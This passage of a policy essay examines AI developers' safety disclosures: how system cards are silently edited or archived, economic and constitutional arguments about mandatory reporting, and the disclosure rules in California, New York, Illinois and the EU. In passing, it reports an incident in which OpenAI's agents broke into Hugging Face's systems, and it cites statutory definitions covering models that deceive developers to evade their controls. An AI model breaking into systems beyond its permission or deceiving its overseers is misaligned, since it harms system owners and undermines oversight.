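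The removal does not show that the agreements had ended. The announcement was an official public statement of which companies had agreed to testing and when the tests would take place, though it was not a safety report. Readers would want that information if a later system card from one of these companies mentioned no government test.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, still had its August 2024 release about testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic online in June 2026 (NIST, 2024). NIST marked the page as updated on 4 February 2025, about two weeks after the change of administration, but the date doesn't show what changed.

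NIST has withheld a finished report on red-teaming, according to a 2025 WIRED investigation. Several people familiar with the matter believed that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment, so this explanation depends on those sources.

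The politics may have been more complicated. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and the Trump administration's AI action plan, published in July 2025, called for the same kind of red-teaming. The plan also called for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its framework for managing AI risks, so officials who worried about the new administration may have been more concerned about terminology than about testing.

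People looking for the withheld report could easily mistake *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, for it. NIST published this report, which describes a NIST pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications for several levels of testing, including red-teaming. Its existence neither confirms nor refutes WIRED's story about the withheld report.

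In August 2026, the White House withheld from the public a framework for evaluating AI models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' warnings that the government might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Without the text, readers of safety reports also cannot compare a company's tests with the framework.

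### Corrections that leave a record

Developers have to be able to correct their reports, since any hundred-page system card will contain some wrong numbers and unclear sentences. A correction damages the record only when readers can no longer find out what the developer claimed before. The GPT-4.5 edit may have both improved the document and damaged the record.

OpenAI's practice has improved since then, at least for some cards. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April, and a note in the introduction states that OpenAI updated the card a day later to add information about safeguards for the API (the interface through which outside developers build the model into their own software). Anyone who had downloaded the first edition could see from the note that it was out of date and which subject to look up. But the note does not mark the new passages, so a reader would still need a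 copy of the first edition to confirm that OpenAI only added text.

Developers have used several other methods, which differ mainly in how much of the old text a reader can recover.

| Method | Example | Does the reader learn of the change? | Can the reader recover the old text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement without notice | GPT-4.5 system card, February 2025 | No | Only from a copy that someone saved |
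| Dated note | GPT-5.5 system card, April 2026 | Yes, with the date and subject | Only from a copy that someone saved |
| Dated changelog | Claude Opus 4.6 system card, February 2026 | Yes, entry by entry | In part, where an entry gives the old figure or wording |
| Redline | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes, if the reader opens the file | Yes, for the editions compared |
| Periodic archive | Anthropic's Transparency Hub | Only by comparing editions | Yes, if an archived edition contains it |

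Anthropic adopted the periodic archive some time after the missing commitments drew attention. By July 2026, it offered a file of archived content from the hub for each half-year since January 2025. This is a good practice, but a six-month file can miss short-lived changes. If a company removed a passage in March and restored it in May, the June file would not show either change.

A redline is the most informative of these methods for a determined reader, but as the ASL-4 case shows, most people will not open a second document full of crossed-out text to check whether a promise has been removed. A short changelog of the important changes, published with the full redline, would serve both kinds of reader. The company would have to be candid in the changelog, because it decides which changes to call important.

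Outside trackers can catch some of these changes, but they also produce false alarms. ConductAtlas recorded that on 7 September 2026 OpenAI removed from its GPT-5 system card page a reference to an article on "the Hugging Face incident", in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had replaced the link with links to three other articles and had not changed the card's central statement about biological harm, although the removal alone could look like an attempt to hide an embarrassing incident.

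The changed links on the GPT-5.5 card's page were a similar case, and ConductAtlas rated that change low in severity. A headline saying that OpenAI had removed a security incident from its system card would have been quite misleading, even though it could be defended as literally true.

### What an archived copy can prove

An archived web page is evidence that the text was at that address when the archive saved it. Two captures can also narrow down when a page was edited. If a sentence appears in the first but not the second, someone removed it between those dates.

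An archive's usefulness for detecting edits depends on how often it captures the page. The disputed line in the GPT-4.5 card was public for only a few hours. An archive that first captured the file the next morning would have saved only the revised version, and a researcher relying on it would have had no reason to think an earlier one existed. Archives also miss some pages entirely, so a missing capture does not show whether a page was ever online.

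A capture of a web page does not necessarily include the files it links to, which is a problem for safety reports because developers often publish them as PDFs. OpenAI's web page for the GPT-4.5 card has the introduction and the risk ratings, but not the section of the PDF that contained the deleted sentence, so even hourly captures of that page would have shown no edit. Copies kept elsewhere can help, such as the copy of the *GPT-4.5 System Card* that a Hugging Face employee uploaded to that site. But such a copy is evidence about the edit only once somebody has worked out which edition it is.

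After the Commerce Department redirected the page, the link still led to a working government website, but the announcement was gone. A program that checked only whether the link worked would have reported no problem.

No archive can show why someone removed a page. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, TIME published an article about the model, took it down, and restored it around the time the model became available. Obsolete noticed that the restored article was stamped 6:45 a.m. Pacific, although it had reappeared at 9:45, and suspected a time zone mix-up. A reader who had seen only the missing page might have suspected that Anthropic had pressed TIME to withdraw the story. In an archive, TIME's apparent scheduling mistake and the Commerce Department's unexplained removal would both appear as a page in one capture and an error message in the next.

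## The case for making disclosure a legal duty, and the objections

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, and asked a group of scholars for advice on how the state should govern AI. The group finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025, two months after the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The group took no side on any particular bill, but argued that transparency should start with requiring developers to publish information about their systems, and that outsiders should verify what developers publish.

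Three weeks later Anthropic, itself a developer, published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which outlines a law that would make the largest developers publish a safety framework, and a system card whenever they deploy a model. Anthropic already did both, so such a law would have required less change from it than from its more secretive rivals. That is a reason to read its argument carefully, though the argument could still be right.

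Together, the two documents make a four-step case for mandatory disclosure. Developers hold evidence that nobody else has. They can drop a promise to publish it without penalty, and those who publish less may gain time on their rivals. Legislators need the evidence before they can sensibly write firmer rules.

### Private evidence and cheap promises

Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier developers have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. They worry about this because of precedents in older industries. Tobacco companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet in 1954 the companies funded public statements that emphasised uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as speculative.

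The scholars say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as cigarette makers. Some commenters on their draft also objected that AI companies, unlike cigarette makers, publish system cards voluntarily. Both points are fair, but the argument doesn't depend on bad motives, because a developer that is merely in a hurry can leave outsiders just as uninformed as one that hides information on purpose.

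Some AI risks are harder for outsiders to study than the risks of smoking were. Researchers could compare deaths among smokers and non-smokers without the cigarette makers' help, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Nobody wants to wait for deaths to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

Mistral favours outside scrutiny of AI models and releases the weights of its own, so anyone can download and test them. In July 2026 it received a failing grade in a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral replied that the index penalised open models, and that "open, independently scrutinized models" were the check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe.

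Open weights do allow deeper inspection, as Bommasani and colleagues agree. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers. Those with open-weight models disclosed more on average. Open weights make a safety report easier to check, but they are a poor replacement for one. The weights contain no record of which tests the developer ran or why it thought the results good enough for release. Outsiders would have to find the money and expertise to repeat the tests. If they then found something alarming, people who wanted to misuse the model would already have copies.

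Companies can easily abandon a promise to publish, and the temptation grows with the stakes. Anthropic argued that a law would ensure that disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful". Seven months later it dropped its own commitment to pause development. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's seven outside reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated pledges to pause. The reviewers mostly share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, and a pledge to pause is different from a pledge to publish. Still, it would be odd to expect companies to keep a pledge to publish more faithfully, since only their reputation enforces either one.

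Reputation does give companies some reason to publish. Questions from journalists may have led Google to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro sooner, but nobody could make Google publish it on the day the model was released.

The argument about competition is less consistent. Bommasani and colleagues warn that competitive pressure may discourage openness. They expect public, verified disclosures to produce a "race to the top" in safety practices, because everyone would see which companies had cut corners. But they also argue that a reporting duty would add little work, since companies already produce much of the information for internal use. If that is right, a company saves hardly any time by skipping a report.

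The two claims are consistent if testing is what takes the time. A developer that must publish its results on release day has to finish testing by then, but without that duty it can release the model first and test it afterwards, as Bankston suspected Google might have done. Neither document includes an estimate of how many days a developer would save.

The last step starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in the first *International AI Safety Report*. Legislators may impose useless rules if they act before the evidence is good, or act too late if they wait for it. A duty to publish is a modest response, because people who disagree about catastrophic risk can still all want to see the test results. In its response to the scholars' draft, Anthropic called transparency potentially "low-cost, high-impact".

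An opponent of regulation might reply that a modest disclosure requirement makes stricter rules more likely. Anthropic did ask for more a year later. Its June 2026 framework, which *Policy on the AI Exponential* accompanies, would add independent evaluation and give governments legal authority to block dangerous deployments. But published results could also show that a feared risk had not appeared, and a legislature that had passed only a reporting law would then have little to undo.

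### When silence gives a developer away

A well-known argument from economics is that no law is necessary. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers who know the quality of their product may all reveal it voluntarily, because buyers take a seller's silence as a sign of low quality. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose four developers know how much harm to expect from their models, and the figures are 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a common scale. Each wants its model to look as harmless as possible. Readers know the four figures but not which developer has which, so they assume that any developer that stays silent has the silent group's average.

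If nobody publishes, readers assume each of the four developers is at the average, 25. The developers at 10 and 20 can improve on that by publishing, so they do. Readers then put the remaining two at their average, 35, so the developer at 30 also does better by publishing. That leaves only the developer at 40, and readers can infer its number from its silence, so a law requiring disclosure would give them no new information.

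Now suppose that publishing is as bad for a developer as 6 extra points. At first only the developer at 10 publishes, because 10 + 6 = 16 is better than the average of 25, whereas 20 + 6 = 26 is not. The average of the silent group then rises to 30, so the developer at 20 publishes too. The remaining two average 35. Publishing would leave the developer at 30 with 36, which is worse, so it stays silent. The developer at 40 also stays silent and is judged as a 35.

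The outcome also depends on what readers expect. If they had assumed from the start that any silent developer was a 40, the developer at 30 would have preferred 36 to 40 and published. When the cost of publishing is between 5 and 10 points, publishing and silence are both stable outcomes, so a strong custom of publishing can partly substitute for a law. If the cost exceeds 10 points, the developer at 30 stays silent whatever readers think.

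In the example, a legal duty would let people tell the model that scores 30 from the one that scores 40, but the two developers would lose 12 points in total. Whether the duty is worth that loss depends on what people can do with the information. The information is more valuable if a government would want to restrict the model that scores 40, or if a hospital would refuse to buy it.

Grossman and Milgrom's result also depends on reports being truthful, readers paying attention, and readers knowing that the developer has something to reveal. All three conditions are harder to meet in AI.

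A developer can usually be uninformative without lying. A reader could not have used the percentage changes in Google's April 2025 card to place Gemini 2.5 Pro on a scale from 10 to 40. Anthropic proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it follows its own safety framework. This would help, but the proposal's wording does not clearly cover a false test result in a system card, and it certainly does not cover a true result that the company chose because it was flattering.

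Customers give safety disclosures less attention than the theory requires. Someone choosing a coding assistant has much more reason to read about how well it codes than about its biological weapons risk. The people a misused model would harm may never have been customers, in which case they cannot punish the developer by switching to a competitor. Bommasani and colleagues similarly write that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society.

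The record is roughly what one would expect if buyers care mainly about capabilities. The companies that Wang and colleagues scored described capabilities much better than they reported safety evaluations. In the 2024 transparency index, developers scored an average of 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what they had done to reduce them.

The missing reports of 2025 were also hard to interpret. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, readers could not tell whether the company had bad results, incomplete results or good results that nobody had written up. Assuming the worst each time would often be unfair, so a developer with something to hide benefits from the doubt.

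### The costs of publishing

The 6 points in the example stand for several real costs, and most of the objections to a legal duty concern one of them.

The most obvious objection to mandatory disclosure is that it could expose trade secrets. When xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argued that its datasets were valuable because they were not public.

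Bommasani and colleagues answer that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give more sensitive material only to the government. The first point is hard to apply because outsiders can't easily tell what competitors know. They acknowledge that the second depends on the government keeping secrets well.

Requiring a safety report is easier to defend than requiring a list of training data. A rival can learn roughly how good a model is from its score on a cybersecurity test, but not how to build one. The rival could often learn the same thing by using the model. Anthropic proposed letting developers redact system cards to protect public safety or the security of the model, but did not list trade secrets as a reason. This suggests that at least one large developer thought it could accept a disclosure rule without that exception.

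Disclosure could also reveal hazardous details, which is a more serious problem. Bommasani and colleagues propose following computer security, where researchers who find a flaw warn the people who can repair it before they tell everyone else. They add that secrecy alone is a poor defence. Warning developers first works for a jailbreak they can block, but nobody can patch a method for making a pathogen. For biological tests, the sensible approach is to publish what the test measured, how the model scored and how far it fell short of an expert, but withhold the questions and answers.

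Bommasani and colleagues suggest that in some cases a government agency or certified auditor could see information withheld from the public, which would at least let someone object to a redaction.

The burden on small firms depends on which companies the law covers. Anthropic suggested exempting companies below thresholds on the order of $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. It later cited the exemption of smaller companies as one reason for endorsing SB 53, California's law on frontier models. But Bommasani and colleagues caution against thresholds based on company size, because a small developer can build an influential and risky model. They give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

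Some scholars prefer thresholds based on danger, such as results on risk evaluations or the number of people who depend on a model. But a developer can't know the evaluation results until it has built the model, or how many people depend on the model until it has released it. It can estimate computing power before training begins, so these scholars would accept that measure as a first filter for finding models to examine more closely. A start-up that can afford to train a frontier model can probably also afford to describe its tests.

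Whoever sets the threshold for disclosure, developers should not be the only ones to decide whether they meet it. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing earlier AI rules in New York, that a law may achieve little if each company decides for itself whether the law applies. OpenAI made this kind of decision when it described GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model".

Publishing can also save a company money by reducing its legal costs. The largest American tobacco companies settled with the states in 1998 after decades of litigation, for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers with sound, independently verified safety practices would face fewer lawsuits if they published those practices. But a developer with poor practices would face more lawsuits, because its report could become evidence against it, so the savings would go mostly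 to companies that already had the least reason to withhold their reports.

### Box-ticking and the incentive not to test

A company can comply with a disclosure law without telling the public anything useful. Some scholars call the pursuit of disclosure without real change "transparency washing". For example, from 1966 every American cigarette packet had to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The tobacco companies had lobbied for that single line instead of a stronger warning, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet.

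Bommasani and colleagues reply that public disclosure gives journalists, researchers and campaigners information they can use, and that governments should plan in advance how they will use it. The cigarette label suggests that the law also has to specify enough content. The scholars' wish for clear standards conflicts somewhat with Anthropic's wish for light ones. Anthropic argued that rigid standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

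A law could avoid much of this conflict by specifying what developers must disclose without prescribing the tests. It could require them to name each test, give the result and state the threshold. Google's bare assurance about Gemini 4 Argon's launch thresholds would not have satisfied such a rule, however much the tests had changed since the law passed.

Another objection is that a developer that must publish every test result may choose not to test. Suppose a developer has not tested its model and thinks harms of 10, 20, 30 and 40 are equally likely. If it runs no tests and readers accept that it doesn't know the harm, they will estimate it at 25. If it tests and must publish, their estimate will still be 25 on average, but the developer will have paid for the tests and may have to delay the release after a bad result. Without a duty to publish, it could test the model and publish only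 a good result. A badly designed disclosure law could therefore leave the public with less evidence than having no law.

This pressure should be weaker than the pressure Karnofsky attributed to Anthropic's old pause commitment, because a developer would have to publish a bad result, but the result would not by itself stop the release.

The obvious remedy is to require testing as well as reporting. Anthropic's plan goes part of the way by requiring developers to explain in a safety framework how they will assess certain risks, including CBRN harms and harms from models acting autonomously. But developers write their own frameworks and could commit to weak tests. A law could also make them list the serious risks they did not test for, which would at least make it harder to present their ignorance of those risks as innocent.

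Outside testing also reduces the incentive, because a developer gains little from avoiding a bad result that someone else will soon find. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour to protect such research. Bommasani and colleagues support this. In discussing a separate system for reporting incidents, they also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from some mandatory reports if it tests sufficiently before release and publishes a summary.

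### Compelled speech

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the court reviews the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts usually apply their strictest test when a law dictates what a speaker must say, and that such laws rarely survive it. Courts are more lenient towards rules on commercial speech, which includes advertising but has uncertain boundaries. They apply their most lenient test to disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial".

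The main AI case so far is xAI's challenge to AB 2013. On 4 March 2026 Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in California, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He considered the summaries of training data that the law requires likely to be commercial speech, since they help the public compare models on the market. But he applied an intermediate test, because the Supreme Court had used the most lenient one only for misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

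xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state's attorney general told the court that the law concerns "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, sided with the state, as its page on *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains. It argued for relaxed review of laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. At the hearing on 18 November the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

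A climate case that the Ninth Circuit decided on 9 November 2026 is probably a closer guide to how courts would treat mandatory safety reports. By two votes to one, the court allowed California to require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that the court saw the emissions figures as factual data relevant to investment and other transactions. The court found a second law, which requires reports on climate-related financial risks, likely unconstitutional because it calls for predictive and subjective judgements. The ruling is preliminary and open to further review, and the dissenting judge would have blocked the emissions reports as well.

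| Test | What the law must satisfy | Disclosures reviewed under it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and narrow tailoring | Social media companies' reports on content moderation; online services' reports on risks to children; climate-related financial risks | Blocked, or likely unconstitutional |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | A substantial interest, directly advanced, by a rule no broader than necessary | AI training-data summaries; a company's own emissions | In force while litigation continues |
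| Lenient review (*Zauderer*) | Factual, uncontroversial content, reasonably related to a substantial interest, without undue burden | Notices about radiation from mobile phones | Upheld |

Safety reports contain both facts and opinions. The number of cybersecurity challenges that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved is a fact. Google's conclusion that the model had not reached a critical capability level is partly a judgement, and so is any forecast of what its successors might do. In the case about children, the Ninth Circuit objected that the law made businesses "opine on" the risk of harmful content. A developer could make the same objection to a law that required it to assess the risk of catastrophe.

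The state could reasonably answer that a safety framework is a policy the company already has, and the judges in the content moderation case suggested that a law could make companies disclose such policies. It is less clear that the subject is uncontroversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts disagree at least as widely about catastrophic risks from AI.

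Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. For a safety report, this means requiring the developer to disclose which tests it ran, the results, the threshold it used and what it decided to do. The threshold may reflect an opinion, but it is a fact that the company used it. xAI could have met such a duty for Grok 4 without saying whether it considered the model dangerous.

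## What the disclosure laws of 2025 and 2026 require

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, three months after Bommasani and colleagues finished their report for the governor. The legislature found in the act that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", a fair description of the previous spring and summer. New York and Illinois have since adopted most of the same text, and the European Union has rules of its own. All four require the largest developers to report on a new model, either to the public or to a regulator, by the day they release it. None of the three state laws has an express rule on how long a report must stay public or whether the developer may rewrite it.

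### Whom SB 53 covers

The act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

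A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This is five times the threshold Anthropic had suggested. Counting affiliates prevents a rich company from escaping the law by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

OpenAI's argument for GPT-4.1 fails under this definition, because a model stays in scope even when a better one exists. But outsiders may struggle to apply the definition, since developers don't have to publish how much computing power they used. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

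SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to include only seven items in their reports: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these concerns safety tests. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that omitted these items would not face one. Bommasani and colleagues had worried about risky models from small companies, which SB 53 mostly leaves to later legislation.

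### The safety framework and the rule on changing it

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from internal use. The company sets its own thresholds, but breaking its published framework violates the law, so the state can enforce it, which it could not do with the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024.

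The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If this rule had applied in October 2024, Anthropic might have had to explain publicly why it was dropping its promise to define ASL-4. The act does not define "material", however, so a company could argue that a general redesign of its safety levels had made the old promise irrelevant.

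The developer doesn't have to keep the previous version online or mark what it changed. Readers get the new text and a reason for the change, but have to find the old text elsewhere to check whether the reason fits. The 30-day deadline for publishing also appears to run from the change itself, so a company could work under looser rules for up to a month before the public heard about them.

### The transparency report

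The deadline is the rule most relevant to the events of 2025. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report can be part of a system card or model card.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, copying, modification or combination with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A release to paying subscribers would be hard to fit into that exception, whatever the company called it. If the law had been in force and Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro had counted as frontier models, their reports would have been due on the days the products launched.

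Large developers must add four summaries to the seven basic items:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps they took to follow the framework for this model

These are mostly facts about what the company did, which is roughly what Sokhansanj and Arnold advised. But the act does not define "summary." A list of tests with scores and thresholds would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a developer could meet the requirement with one sentence saying that all results were acceptable, as Google wrote of Gemini 4 Argon's red-team tests.

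The required disclosures also cover less than most system cards do, because they concern only catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A developer can therefore comply without reporting anything about bias, which the companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 had promised to cover.

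The oversight condition may exclude more than legislators intended. A model that helps a human hacker plan and run an attack is acting under human supervision, so developers may not have to include test results on that danger in the required summaries. Google's alert threshold for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned this kind of help.

Developers change their models often, but the act requires a new report only after a substantial modification. Each large developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the company itself sets the test for when it must publish another report.

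### False statements, redactions and penalties

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large developer from misleading people about whether it follows its framework. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Together they cover more than Anthropic's 2025 proposal, because they can also apply to a false test result.

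A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers should therefore at least learn the developer's stated reason, which the Seoul commitments did not ensure.

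However, because the law asks for summaries, a developer can easily avoid the redaction rules by leaving a bad detail out of the summary instead of redacting it. Such an omission is probably not a redaction, so the developer would not have to explain it or retain anything. It would only have to make sure that the remaining text was not misleading.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. For the smallest company that counts as large, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The act doesn't specify whether a report that is 23 days late counts as one violation or several, which could change the total considerably.

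### What only the state sees

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The wording does not require an assessment each quarter, but each developer's framework must explain how the developer assesses these risks, so a developer that never assessed them would be violating its own framework.

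Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases outside testing where a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

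The public can't obtain the internal-use summaries or the incident reports through California's Public Records Act. From 2027 the office will publish an annual account of incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the details. If a company uses a model only internally, the public may learn only the general approach described in the framework.

The developer must publish the transparency report on its website but need not send a copy to the state. The state therefore receives confidential summaries about internal use but no official copy of the report that the public is supposed to rely on.

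### New York's additions

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

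New York's amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) follows California's law on the size thresholds, the contents of the transparency report, the ban on misleading statements and the five-year retention of redacted information. It requires slightly more of frameworks, which must describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. They must also send confidential summaries on internal use every three months unless the state agrees to a different schedule, whereas developers in California can set a different schedule themselves.

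New York will fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Each developer must also file a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list will show which developers accept that they are covered, but not which of their models are.

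The office can also write rules. The act lets it consider further "reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. The office could arguably require a version history or a deposited copy of every report without new legislation.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use the same core template. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, keeps California's thresholds and New York's 72-hour deadline and higher penalty for repeat violations. It also requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can check developers' claims more easily.

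According to METR, most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start a year later. In 2027, a large developer's report must therefore summarise assessments under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires one.

From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

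In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. Once the auditor delivers the report, the developer has 30 days to release a redacted version to the public, along with a summary. It must keep the unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, which is the longest retention period in these laws.

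METR reads the audit as procedural, meaning that the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required process, not whether its models are safe. That seems right, but the process includes more than publishing on time. The same section of the act that requires reporting also bans misleading statements, so an auditor who found that a public summary misrepresented the test results would have good grounds to report a deviation.

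State officials may see less than the auditor does. The act gives the emergency management agency and the attorney general access to the audit report "with redactions". But it also exempts any unredacted audit reports they hold from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected them to have some. The act doesn't specify how the officials would get unredacted reports.

### California's rules for auditors

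On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that regulate auditors, but California did not copy the audit requirement. SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

Developers do not have to hire a designated organisation, but the law gives them a mild incentive to do so, because evidence that an auditor followed a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and possible conflicts of interest, but it does not have to publish its findings about any model.

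The companion bill, AB 1405, became law on the same day (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). It creates a state registry of AI auditors and requires anyone who offers or conducts AI audits to register, according to another Wiley alert, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. CIO Dive reports that the law also sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity. The registry lists auditors, not safety reports, so it will help a reader find out who checked a report but not what the report originally contained.

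### The European rules

The EU's AI Act applies to more models because its presumptive threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European AI Office can add models below the threshold or exempt models above it. According to METR, developers had to comply from 2 August 2025, and the office could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

A Code of Practice explains one way to comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, but the act still applies to it, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies.

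A signatory must send the AI Office a "safety and security model report" before it puts a covered model on the European market. The European report is much more demanding than an American transparency report. It describes the model's architecture and capabilities, the safeguards, and the involvement of independent evaluators. It also explains how the developer identified and analysed the risks, and justifies the conclusion that they are acceptable. The risks include harmful manipulation, which the state laws omit, and "cyber offense" in general.

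The code also recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days with a model before its release. Signatories should normally engage independent outside evaluators for each new model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe to or safer than an earlier one. Access before release gives outsiders a chance to find problems while the developer can still delay the launch.

The public gets much less than European officials do. A signatory has to publish a summary of the model report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it may redact the summary. The same condition applies to the safety framework. A company could give officials several hundred pages and the public nothing, if it could defend the view that publication would not reduce the risk.

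California's attorney general can read the reports developers publish but has no routine way to see the underlying evidence. The EU's AI Office can see that evidence, but European citizens have to trust its staff to read it carefully. A developer that sells in both places must follow both sets of rules, so the public and regulators should each get some of the information.

European penalties can also be much larger. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

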